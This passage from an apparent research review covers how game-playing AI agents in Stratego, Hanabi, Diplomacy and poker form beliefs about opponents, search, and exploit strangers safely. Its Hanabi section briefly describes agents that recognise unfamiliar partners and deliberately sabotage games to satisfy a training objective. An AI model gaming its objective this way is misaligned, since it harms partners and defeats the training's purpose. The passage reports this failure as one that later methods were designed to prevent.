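An advantage of 0.01 is worth half a percentage point in the chance of winning, and it could easily be an error. If the forecasts for a move vary from one imagined army to the next with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 armies has a standard error of nearly 0.03, though testing every move against the same armies cancels some of this noise. With the penalty, a small advantage changes the policy only slightly, but without the penalty the program switches to B almost every time. The program reacts the same way in each case when the advantage exists only because the move network has an odd habit when choosing the opponent's moves.

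If the move network has wrongly learned almost never to play a good move, the penalty keeps that move rare unless the search finds a large advantage in playing it.

### What the ratings show

Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the search in Elo, the rating system used in chess:

| Version of the search | Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search, move network alone | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
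| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Beliefs calculated for a random opponent | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the network's policy (β = 0.05) | 2160 | 2124–2201 |
| No penalty for leaving the network's policy (β = 0) | 1733 | 1701–1761 |
| No penalty for straying from random moves (α = 0) | 2174 | 2138–2215 |

The full search gained 123 Elo points, which by the usual formula corresponds to a score of about 67%, counting draws as half. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, partly because good players randomise so much.

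Removing the network penalty made the program 362 points weaker than it was with no search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the search found moves that exploited the move network's quirks but failed against other opponents. Both versions used the same belief network, so the damage came from how strongly the program acted on its simulations.

Changing the belief mattered much less. The version in the third row replaced the belief network with probabilities for an opponent who chooses both setup and moves at random. That belief is false about any competent player, yet the search still beat the move network alone, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. A human player's army probably looks more like Ataraxos's own than like a random one, so searching from the self-play belief probably helps against people too, even though that belief is partly false about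 them.

The learned belief scored 70 points more than the random one, though here the intervals overlap, between 2177 and 2188. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, a gap this large would arise by luck only about 2% of the time, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 130 points. The ratings come from games against programs, so they don't measure how much the learned belief helps against a person. The random belief was tested only with the penalty in place, and a false belief might do much more harm without it.

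### Self-play values, whoever the opponent is

Sokota and colleagues write that the averages from the search approximate the value of each move in self-play "regardless of the policy of the opponent". If Pim Niemeijer, the champion who lost to Ataraxos, always put his Flag in the front row, the averages would not reflect this habit.

However, the search repeats a step of self-play training, with more computation and for the current decision only. It isn't meant to find the best response to Niemeijer. If such steps bring the policy closer to equilibrium during training, another one should do the same during a match. The self-play belief is the right one to use for this purpose, even if it is false about Niemeijer.

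Correcting only the belief could make things worse. Suppose the program had the true probabilities for Niemeijer's pieces but still used its move network to choose his moves. The simulations would then combine his army with the way a copy of the program would play it, so their averages would describe play against an opponent who doesn't exist. This search might still be better than one that uses the self-play belief, but the argument about repeating a training step would no longer support it.

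The argument also assumes that self-play could have reached the position, which may not be true if a stranger has made moves that a copy of the program never would.

*Dou dizhu*, the card game with a landlord and two peasants, provides some evidence on how well this kind of search works against strangers. Sokota and colleagues measured the program's average score with and without search against its own policy network and against two programs developed separately:

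| Opponent | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own policy network | 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 | 0.047 |
| DouZero | 0.286 | 0.350 | 0.064 |

Search helped against all three, but only about half as much against the strangers. Luck can't explain the difference for PerfectDou, and probably can't for DouZero. False beliefs about the strangers' cards and wrong predictions of their play would both have this effect. But the strangers are also weaker players, and search may help less in games the program is already winning.

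### Partners who search

A search can also make the program's beliefs wrong about copies of itself. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) studied this in Hanabi, where a player searches over the cards that might be in its own hand. An earlier method, SPARTA, lists every hand the player could have and checks which ones fit the partner's actions. *Learned Belief Search* replaced the list with a belief network trained on self-play games. Its program departs from its trained policy only if another action looks better by more than 0.05 points, a cruder safeguard than Ataraxos's penalty.

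With the usual five cards each, the trained policy averaged 24.08 points. The exact method raised this to 24.52 and took 215 seconds a game, while the learned belief gave 24.48 in 47 seconds. With six cards, the exact method took 1,747 seconds and the learned belief took 42. With seven, the exact method's list no longer fitted in 64 gigabytes of memory.

These scores come from games in which only one player searched. When both players searched, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. The belief network had learned what a partner's hint implies when the partner follows the trained policy. A partner who searches sometimes gives a different hint, so each player misread the other even though they were identical.

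The two-player Hanabi version of Ataraxos doesn't have this problem. It averages 24.454 points without search, 24.614 when one player searches and 24.654 when both do. With five players, the average rises from 23.485 to 24.410 when everyone searches. Ataraxos's search makes only limited changes to the trained policy, which may keep each player's moves close enough to what the others expect. This explanation is only a guess, because the two projects also differ in other ways.

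Hu and colleagues found signs that search leads to positions where the learned belief is unreliable. Simulating to the end of the game gave slightly lower scores than stopping after 16 steps, and the belief network failed completely in 0.1% of games instead of 0.0083%. They suggest retraining the network on games played with search. A related method, belief fine-tuning, continues to train the belief network during a game so that it reflects the players' current policies, including changes made by search. This can correct a belief about a partner whose policy the program knows, but not about a stranger, because the program needs the partner's policy to generate the right training data.

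### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

If a search assumes that the opponent will follow one fixed policy after the simulation stops, it can produce a strategy that this opponent couldn't exploit but a real one could. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with the doubled rock-paper-scissors game. Player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will then play the equilibrium. Rock, Paper and Scissors are all worth zero against that player, so the search gives no reason to prefer the equilibrium policy to playing Scissors every time.

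Their remedy is to let the simulated opponent choose among several policies for the rest of the game. If player 2 can choose "always Rock", "always Paper" or "always Scissors", then playing Scissors every time loses 2 points a round to "always Rock". Only the equilibrium mixture of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors holds player 2 to an average of zero. Player 2 must choose without seeing player 1's hidden action, or it would pick the winning reply each time.

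In poker, the researchers made some of these alternative policies by taking a trained policy and exaggerating one tendency, such as by multiplying the probability of folding by ten. They made others by repeatedly calculating a strong reply to the program's latest solution. Four policies on the second betting round and ten on the first were enough. The opponent chooses a policy separately in each situation where the simulation stops, so ten policies and 100 situations allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The program ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier champion programs. It won by only 0.006 and 0.011 big blinds a hand, each about two standard deviations above zero.

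This method relies less on predicting what the opponent will do, but it doesn't correct a false belief about what the opponent is holding. So when a search begins in the middle of a hand, the researchers combine the method with the limits from safe solving. The method is also defensive. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that standard searches assume optimal play after the simulation stops, so they can't exploit the opponent's later mistakes, and it proposes a search that can.

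Ataraxos doesn't let its simulated opponent choose between policies. A natural next experiment would be to let it choose from a few versions of the move network, such as one that attacks hidden pieces more often. This might allow a smaller penalty without the overfitting.

### Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that searches without a learned belief about the opponent's position. It plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. The number of positions that fit what a player has seen often reaches a million and can reach a billion.

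Safe solving as used in poker would also have to consider what the opponent thinks is possible, what the opponent thinks the player thinks is possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two very different positions linked by nine levels of such reasoning. In two-player Texas Hold'em, the whole set of possibilities linked this way contains about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, it can contain 10¹⁸ positions.

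Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits its observations, and before each move it samples at most a few hundred of them. It adds these to the tree of possibilities left over from its previous search and calculates an approximate equilibrium for the resulting small game. The tree includes some positions that Obscuro knows are false but the opponent might believe, which allows it to bluff. Obscuro drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows the position is false.

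This method has no general guarantee of safety, because a position it drops can matter to the right decision. The forecasts at the edge of the tree are also simplified. They come from Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that evaluates positions as if both players could see the whole board. Obscuro also limits its randomness by choosing among at most the three most likely moves, and Zhang and Sandholm found that this made a significant difference in practice.

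Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. Zhang and Sandholm also tested it in about 120 games against people, including the top-ranked player, and conclude that it is stronger than any human. These results suggest that a search can work well without either a self-play belief or a formal guarantee, at least in a game where the program can list the possible positions.

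Sokota and colleagues think ideas from Obscuro could improve their Stratego search, which can gain only so much from a single update. Stratego has too many possible armies to list, so the new version would probably still have to draw a few hundred from a belief network. If that network learned from games in which nobody put the Flag in the front row, the sample would almost never include an army with the Flag there, and the search would rarely take that possibility into account.

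## Does training against more varied opponents help?

A caller who learned the betting game against a single bettor expects every stranger to bluff at that bettor's rate. Training against many bettors can teach the caller that opponents differ, and how to use a stranger's early bets to work out which of those bettors the stranger resembles. The extra opponents usually come from older versions of the agent, other agents trained for the purpose, or records of human play.

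### What an agent believes after meeting several types

Suppose type k of training opponent has its own policy and turns up in a share w_k of the games, and the agent doesn't know which type it is facing. Its correct belief about a hidden fact h is an average of the beliefs for each type:

P(h | actions) = sum over k of P(k | actions) × P_k(h | actions)

P(k | actions) ∝ w_k × P_k(actions)

P_k(h | actions) is the belief that would be right against type k alone, and P_k(actions) is how often type k acts this way, averaged over what it might be hiding. The more likely a type is to act as the opponent did, the more weight the belief for that type gets. A belief network trained on these games will approach this weighted average by matching frequencies, provided its inputs include enough of the opponent's past play to tell the types apart.

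Suppose half the training bettors bluff with one weak hand in ten and the other half bluff with every weak hand. After a first bet, the caller puts the chance of a weak hand at 11/31, the same as for a single bettor with b = 0.55. The caller can adapt over later hands. The frequent bluffer never checks, so after one check the caller knows it faces the cautious type, and its belief after a bet drops to 1/11, which is correct for that type. After ten bets in a row, the frequent bluffer is about 395 times as likely as the cautious one, and the belief rises to nearly 1/2, the correct value for the frequent bluffer.

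Now the caller faces a stranger who bluffs with 80% of weak hands, and so checks one hand in ten. At the first check, the caller becomes certain that it faces the cautious type, although the stranger plays much more like the other type. It then puts the probability of a bluff at 1/11 after every bet, when the true probability is 4/9. If it acts on that belief and always folds, it concedes 0.90 a hand, whereas calling half the time would concede 0.75. Varied training has made the agent worse against this stranger, since a caller trained only against a bettor with b = 0.55 would have kept its estimate at 11/31, called every bet, and conceded 0.60.

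The example is extreme because one type never checks. If that type checked even one weak hand in a hundred, the stranger's many bets would eventually outweigh the occasional check, and the caller would settle on a belief near 1/2. So a population helps most when it includes a player similar to the stranger and its members occasionally make unusual plays.

### Past selves

In the betting game, an agent that always responds to its latest opponent never settles on a strategy. Fictitious play avoids this by having the caller respond to the mix of all past bettors. If half of them never bluffed and half always did, the caller's belief after a bet is 1/3, the equilibrium figure.

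Heinrich and Silver had to approximate this average, because a network can't store every past version of itself. In their method, Neural Fictitious Self-Play, each agent mostly plays its average policy but uses its current best response about a tenth of the time. It records its moves only when it plays the best response, and a second network learns to imitate them. In Leduc poker, the memory held 2 million moves, sampled so that early and late ones had an equal chance of being kept. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent moves instead, learning diverged, which suggests that the method depended on moves from older versions of the agent. In limit Texas Hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, the method approached the strength of the best programs of the time, which relied on expert knowledge of poker.

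The 2026 agent for Generals.io, a strategy game with a hidden map, uses a kind of averaging that takes much less computation. It trains only against its current self, but in matches it uses a running average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka, Lisý and Schmid compared the averaged network with the latest one in three large training runs. From the 4,000th round on, the averaged network was ahead at every check, by 65 Elo points overall. They suggest that averaging retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer faces, and that it also smooths out abrupt changes, but the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

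These past versions all come from one learning process. The early ones play strangely, but a half-trained network's mistakes may not resemble a person's habits. If no version made a tiny bet for a good reason, averaging over them adds no information about strangers who make such bets for good reasons.

### Growing a population

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, is a method for adding opponents deliberately. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as a loop:

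1. Start with one policy per player, which acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Choose a mixture of each player's policies, for instance an equilibrium of the game in the table.
4. Train a new policy as a best response to the others' mixture, add it to the population, and return to step 2.

Suppose the population for the betting game already includes bettors who always bluff, bettors who never bluff, callers who always call, and callers who never call. The bettor wins 0.50 or 1.00 a hand, depending on the pairing. At the equilibrium among these policies, each player uses each of their two policies half the time, which is also the equilibrium of the whole betting game.

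The fourth step can also correct beliefs that self-play leaves uncorrected. If the caller would fold to a tiny bet, a new bettor trained only to beat that caller has an incentive to try tiny bets with weak hands. The caller then gets practice against deliberate tiny bets. But the loop adds only policies that profit against the current mixture, so the population still won't include a player who makes tiny bets out of habit, at a loss, as a stranger might.

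DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of main agents and exploiters. Some exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and others to find weaknesses in the whole pool. AlphaStar also learned from human games, so its success doesn't show how much the exploiters contributed. In the Go experiments, after nine rounds of attack and defence, the defender still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker.

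PSRO takes a lot of computation and time because each best response is a full training run, and the next one can't start until it finishes. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) was designed to remove this bottleneck, and its agent beat every existing program at Barrage, the short version of Stratego. Researchers are still trying to make PSRO more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is meant to reduce the experience needed, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) is meant to do without simulated games.

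### Strong agents that did without

Ataraxos, which was trained without a population of opponents, now has the best results at Barrage, where it beat three of the four top-ranked people. Rudolph and colleagues compared 7,000 training runs and found that methods based on double oracle, the idea behind PSRO, did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient self-play.

Generals.io provides the most direct before-and-after comparison. The earlier agent trained against a pool of three of its own checkpoints. Whenever it won more than 60% of its games against the pool, a new snapshot replaced the oldest. The later agent trained without the pool or the human games and led all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder.

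This shows that an agent can beat strong people at a two-player game without training against a population, but it doesn't show that the pool was useless. Straka, Lisý and Schmid don't report training the later agent with a pool for comparison, and that agent had far more experience than the earlier one. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* attributes most of even the earlier agent's climb to rewards for land, army and castles rather than to the pool. The pool and these rewards were both ways of coping with a slow simulator, and Straka no longer needed them once the simulator became about 10,000 times faster.

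### Hanabi partners that only pretend to differ

Every Hanabi team can invent its own conventions, so an agent that has encountered several should cope better with a new partner. In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) generated a population of agents with different styles and gave their player a simple strategy for adapting to its partner's apparent style. MIT News reported that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that training with diverse teammates helped an agent work with unfamiliar programs.

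Training partners that differ in a useful way is hard. A natural method is to train each new agent to score well with its own copy and badly with the existing agents, but the easiest way to do both is to recognize strangers and sabotage the game. For example, two copies might always open with a hint of "3" and answer it by discarding their oldest card. If its partner answers any other way, the agent loses on purpose. This agent meets both training goals, but its conventions in ordinary play may be the same as the existing agents'.

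A learner that trains with saboteurs comes to expect that any partner who sees an unexpected move will play useless cards from then on. Few other partners do this.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, designed their method to produce agents that are diverse and skilled but don't sabotage. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes the method's results in Hanabi as very strong and explains how it uses hidden information. When an agent plays with a stranger in training, the method looks for hidden cards that would make the same observations plausible in a game with the agent's own copy. Training then uses those imagined cards, so the agent can't tell which kind of game it is in, and a secret greeting no longer helps. The method needs hidden information, because a game where both players see everything has no alternative hidden cards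 to imagine.

Training with varied partners from one family of agents may still not prepare an agent for partners from another. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) reports that leading Hanabi agents designed to play with unfamiliar partners did poorly with agents trained by different learning methods.

### Diplomacy without human data

The board game Diplomacy shows what human data can add. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone can see every unit, but all players write their orders at the same time, so the hidden information is what the others are ordering. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, yet they still need each other, because one player's unit can support another's attack. The supporting order must name the exact move, so a wrong guess about an ally's plan wastes the order.

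Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after a statistical adjustment for luck, even though the humans could play unlimited practice games against it. An exploiter trained against a frozen copy of DORA won 90.5% of games, which shows that DORA was still far from equilibrium.

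The researchers put one agent in a seven-player game with six copies of another. If the two agents were equally strong, the single agent would score 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, uses networks trained on human games. The "human-start agent" also began with networks trained on human games, but then improved through self-play.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
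| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

Every newcomer except the human-start agent among SearchBots did worse than the agents it joined, even when it came from another run of the same program. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play leads to different equilibria, in which agents have different expectations about who supports whom. The human-start agent did well against SearchBot because it began near human play. It got its best results when the researchers stopped self-play from changing the network that proposes its moves.

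### Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the agent near human play throughout training. They first trained a network to imitate people, giving a policy τ. In self-play, each player then maximises

(average score) − λ × D(π, τ)

where D measures how far the player's policy, π, has moved from τ, as in Ataraxos's search. If Q(a) is the average score after action a, the solution is

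π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B scores 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B 94% of the time. So λ controls how much the player imitates people rather than playing to win, and each value defines a type of opponent.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, uses a mixture of such types to predict the other players. When it searches for a move, it usually gives equal weight to four values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and chooses its own move using the lowest. It doesn't update the weights based on a player's earlier moves, so it allows for differences between people without working out which type each player is.

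The researchers tested two versions, trained with different values of λ, in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. BRBot, another of the programs, had learned a best response to the program that only imitated people.

| Agent | Average score among varied programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
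| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Each agent played 50 games with people, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 points. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its lead over BRBot could easily be. Bakhtin and colleagues say this too, and caution that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans. DORA, which was superhuman in two-player games, was about average in these seven-player games.

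### The same penalty in Hanabi

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* applies this idea to hidden cards. The researchers trained an imitator on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena, then used search with several values of λ to generate games by more skilful but still human-like players. They trained a network on those games to serve as the human model. The agent learned to play well with this model, with a small penalty for moves that people wouldn't make.

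They also trained a belief network on games between the agent and a version of the human model, so it learned what a hint from a humanlike partner implies about the agent's own cards. The agent's search also used the human model to predict the partner's replies. This avoids the mismatch that would arise if Ataraxos combined true probabilities for Niemeijer's army with moves from its own network.

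In the test with anonymous partners, the 56 players averaged 17.18 points with this agent, 16.73 with a simpler agent that had learned a best response to the plain imitator, and 14.54 with human experts. The standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5, so the difference between the two agents is too small to show that either is better, and even the lead over the experts could be due to chance.

The simpler agent had averaged 23.19 points with the imitator it trained with, over 6 points more than with these people. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to the imitator's flaws. In another test, experts played repeatedly with both agents, for 224 games in all. They averaged 22.23 points with the human-regularised agent and 21.21 with the simpler one. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the agents were equally good.

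Using human data doesn't always work better than a good method without it. The off-belief agent, which used none, came first in the 2025 tests with human proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues call for techniques that make better use of limited human data.

### When variety is worth its cost

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent doesn't need correct beliefs about strangers if it plays close enough to equilibrium. The evidence from poker-sized games, Stratego and Generals.io suggests using compute for well-tuned self-play before building a population of opponents. Exploiters are still useful for testing. DORA beat the best humans at two-player Diplomacy, but it took a trained exploiter to show how much still needed fixing.

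Records of human games become more useful if the aim is to win as much as possible from ordinary people, since that depends on how those people bluff. They also help when players need to cooperate, because self-play can settle on conventions that nobody else uses. But a large collection may not exist, and it covers only the people whose games it contains. Besides human records, the Hanabi agent needed 500 graphics processors running for 42 hours to generate its training games.

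A Stratego training run costs less than $8,000, so training ten opponents separately would cost less than $80,000. But if all ten learned that putting the Flag in the front row loses games, a mixture of them would still give that placement a probability near zero. Adding a few opponents that imitate people might provide more useful variety than adding another ten strong programs, because people sometimes choose setups that a program would abandon early in training.

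## Can a program learn its opponent during play without becoming exploitable itself?

Bayes' rule requires the opponent's policy, but a self-trained program substitutes its own. Opponent modelling instead uses an estimate of how the actual opponent plays. In the betting example, a caller that works out that a stranger bluffs with one weak hand in ten can use b = 0.1 instead of 1/2, which corrects its belief about the stranger's hand after a bet.

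The caller has to make this estimate from a limited number of hands, many of which end without anyone showing their cards. It also has to decide how much to rely on the estimate, since relying on it puts the minimax guarantee at risk.

### A prior, an update and a response

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, describe how to do this in poker. (The work dates from 2005.) The method has three steps:

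1. Before the match, give every policy the opponent might have a probability. This is the prior.
2. After each hand, update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the chance that each policy would have produced that hand.
3. Work out a response to the updated probabilities and play it for the next hand.

In the betting example, a policy is just a value of b. These are the chances of everything the caller might see in one hand:

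| What the caller sees | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A bet, a call and a weak hand | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A bet, a call and a strong hand | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A bet, after which the caller folds | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose the caller considers only b = 0.1 and b = 0.5, and starts by thinking them equally likely. In ten hands, the stranger checks four times, shows a strong hand after three called bets, and bets three more times when the caller folds. The odds in favour of b = 0.1 are now

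(0.45/0.25)⁴ × (0.50/0.50)³ × (0.55/0.75)³ ≈ 4.1

so the caller puts the probability that b = 0.1 at about 80%.

The three strong hands made no difference, because a player always bets a strong hand, whatever b is. Someone who only counted bluffs among the called bets would have found none in three and concluded that the stranger never bluffs.

Southey and colleagues compared their method with Vexbot, a program that relied on such counts, and found that Vexbot could come to believe its opponent would always show a winning hand. It would then fold nearly every time in certain situations, and because it folded, it didn't see the cards that would have corrected the belief. Self-confirming equilibrium allows this kind of superstition, but Vexbot acquired it during a match.

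A prior makes such extreme conclusions less likely. For the small game of Leduc poker, Southey and colleagues chose one that acts as if the program had already seen the opponent fold, call and raise twice each in every situation. If the opponent then raises four times out of four, the program estimates the chance of a raise at 60%, not 100%.

In the third step, the program can find the best response to all the policies at once, weighted by their probabilities, or respond only to the most probable one. It can also draw one policy at random according to the probabilities and respond to that, which is called Thompson sampling. The random draw makes the program vary its play, so it keeps testing parts of the opponent's policy that it would otherwise never see.

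### The cards that nobody shows

Poker players usually reveal their cards only if nobody folds, so the hands a program sees are not a fair sample. Suppose a stranger is dealt strong and weak hands equally often, bets all of them in the first of two rounds, then folds 80% of the weak ones in the second. If the program never folds, 1,000 deals end with 500 strong hands and 100 weak ones shown. Judging from those hands alone, the program would estimate that one in six first-round bets comes from a weak hand, when the true figure is one in two.

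Southey and colleagues correct this by including the hidden hands. When somebody folds, the program adds up the chance of the observed actions over all the cards the opponent could have held:

P(actions | policy) = sum over h of P(h) × P(actions | h, policy)

In the example, about 500 weak hands must have been dealt, and the caller has seen only 100 of them, so the 400 hidden hands were weak. Policies that fold many weak hands in the second round therefore become more probable.

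This makes calculation harder. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives an exact method for the type of prior that Southey and colleagues used in Leduc poker, but leaves for future work the cases where the opponent's cards are only sometimes visible.

In Stratego, the opponent chooses the setup, so a program can't correct its sample of revealed pieces as it could with a known deck of cards. If the program sees the enemy Flag only when capturing it, it will learn mostly about Flags that were easy to find. Its data will also lack the pieces that stay at the back and never fight, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

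### How many hands it takes

Suppose the stranger's true rate is 0.1 and the caller is comparing it with 0.5. A caller that calls every bet typically needs about 25 hands to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of 0.1. One that folds to every bet needs about 49, because it never sees the hands the stranger bet with. Calling gives the caller more information per hand, but against this stranger it also earns 0.40 less per hand than folding.

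In real poker, a program has to learn far more than one number about its opponent, and Southey and colleagues thought that a match against a person might last only two or three hundred hands. They tested their method in matches of 200 hands, using 1,000 policies drawn from the prior as candidates for the opponent's strategy. In Leduc poker, it quickly learned to exploit opponents drawn from the same prior, and two of the three kinds of response reached a steady rate of winning within ten hands. But Southey and colleagues acknowledge that facing opponents from its own prior is the best possible situation for a Bayesian program.

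Against an equilibrium player, the program became nearly certain of one of its 1,000 candidate policies in fewer than 20 hands, although the equilibrium policy was almost certainly not among them. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so one of them will usually end up with most of the probability even if all are wrong. Southey and colleagues note that more candidates would reduce the problem.

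In limit Texas Hold'em, a program almost never sees the same situation twice, so it has to generalise. Southey and colleagues had an expert describe a policy with ten numbers, including how often the player bluffs compared with the equilibrium rate. One observed bluff then changes the estimate for every situation where bluffing is possible. Even so, across 280 matches the method did about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage towards the end. They suggest that 200 hands may not be enough in a game this large.

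### What acting on the model risks

Let c be the probability that the caller calls a bet. A bettor with b = 0.1 wins 0.55 + 0.4c a hand on average, and one who always bluffs wins 1 − 0.5c.

| Calling rate c | Conceded if b = 0.1 | Conceded if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Each cut of 0.1 in the calling rate gains 0.04 a hand if the model is right and loses 0.05 if the stranger bluffs every time. If these are the only possibilities, folding more wins more on average when the caller is more than 5/9 sure of the model. If the first cut is worth making, so are all the others. A caller that is 60% sure and maximizes its expected winnings will therefore never call. It expects to gain 0.02 a hand but risks losing 0.25.

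The model doesn't have to be exact. Always folding gains 0.25 − b/2 a hand compared with equilibrium play, so it helps against any stranger who bluffs with less than half of their weak hands. But if b is 0.49, the gain is only 0.005 a hand, while the possible loss is still 0.25. The best response to an opponent who is nearly at equilibrium can therefore risk a large loss for a very small gain.

### Restricted responses

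One remedy is to calculate a response to an opponent who might not follow the model. As Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, explain, Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced the restricted Nash response in 2007. It is the program's side of an equilibrium in a modified game, where the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The free opponent will do as much damage as possible, so the program in effect maximises

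p × (winnings against the model) + (1 − p) × (winnings against the worst possible opponent)

When p is 0, the policy is ordinary equilibrium play, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. For any p in between, any other policy that does better against the model does worse against its own worst-case opponent. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but then a policy that wins more against the model may not win more against the real opponent.

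In the betting example with a model of b = 0.1, the caller keeps calling half the time as long as p is below 5/9, because the free bettor can then bluff often enough to bring the overall rate up to 1/2. Above 5/9, even constant bluffing by the free bettor leaves the rate below 1/2, so the caller always folds. With a model of b = 0.49, the caller starts folding only when p exceeds 98%. The method therefore doesn't take a large risk for a tiny gain unless confidence in the model is almost complete.

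A larger game has many such switches at different values of p, so the trade-off is more gradual. In Leduc poker, Li and Huang gave the program an exact model of an opponent who calls far too often. With p = 0.5, the restricted response captured 46% of the possible gain and was only 6% as exploitable as the best response.

A program that tosses a coin before each hand to choose between equilibrium play and the best response is much more exploitable than one that plays a restricted response. Li and Huang built both kinds of policy with p = 0.5 and the same estimated model. A perfect opponent could win 2.04 chips a hand from the coin-tossing policy and 0.15 from the restricted response.

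The data-biased response, which Johanson and Michael Bowling introduced in 2009, applies the restriction separately in each situation where the opponent acts. A program can then use a high p for ordinary bets it has seen 300 times and a low p for a tiny bet it has seen twice. Neither method limits how exploitable the resulting strategy can be, so someone has to choose p and then measure the strategy's exploitability.

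### Staking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. For a single hand in the betting game, this rules out any calling rate except one half. But over a match, a program can take risks after its opponent has lost something through mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies repeated games of this kind and, according to Li and Huang, gives the program an explicit risk allowance that depends on the opponent model and the match history.

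The natural rule is to risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. Suppose a stranger bets only 0.1 with each of five strong hands, and the caller calls each time. An ordinary bet would have won the stranger 0.4 more per hand on average, so the stranger has given away 2 pots in total. Folding to every ordinary bet risks 0.25 a hand, so the caller can do this for eight hands. Calling 40% of the time risks 0.05 a hand, so the caller can do that for 40 hands. Either way, the caller expects to gain 1.6 in total if the stranger bluffs with one weak hand in ten, and even a perfect opponent can't push the caller's average for the match below the guarantee.

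The allowance can't include winnings that come from luck. A caller that took more risks after every lucky streak would give a good opponent extra profit in those matches and gain nothing in the unlucky ones to make up for it, so its overall average would fall below the value of the game. Hidden cards also make the allowance harder to calculate. When a caller folds, it can't tell whether it escaped a strong hand or gave in to a bluff, so a strictly safe program has to assume the worse of the two.

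This rule can prevent a caller from ever exploiting an opponent's mistake. Suppose a stranger bluffs with one weak hand in ten but otherwise plays well. A caller who calls half the time gains nothing from this mistake, because b doesn't affect how much that caller loses. The allowance therefore stays at zero, and the caller can never start folding more. To win the extra 0.20 a hand from this stranger, the caller has to accept some risk of finishing below the guarantee.

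Ordinary safe exploitation also requires a known equilibrium, which limits it to small games. Jeary and Turrini adapt it to programs with only an approximate equilibrium by replacing the value of the game with the worst possible result of the program's current policy. For example, a caller who calls 60% of the time could already concede up to 0.80 a hand, and can move to any rate between 40% and 60% without raising that maximum. Against a stranger with b = 0.1, moving to 40% reduces what the caller concedes from 0.79 to 0.71 a hand.

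Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, also argue that the traditional standard of safety is too strict, because in complex games even a program that makes no attempt to exploit its opponents may already be exploitable. They propose a different standard, adaptation safety.

### A fixed budget for risk

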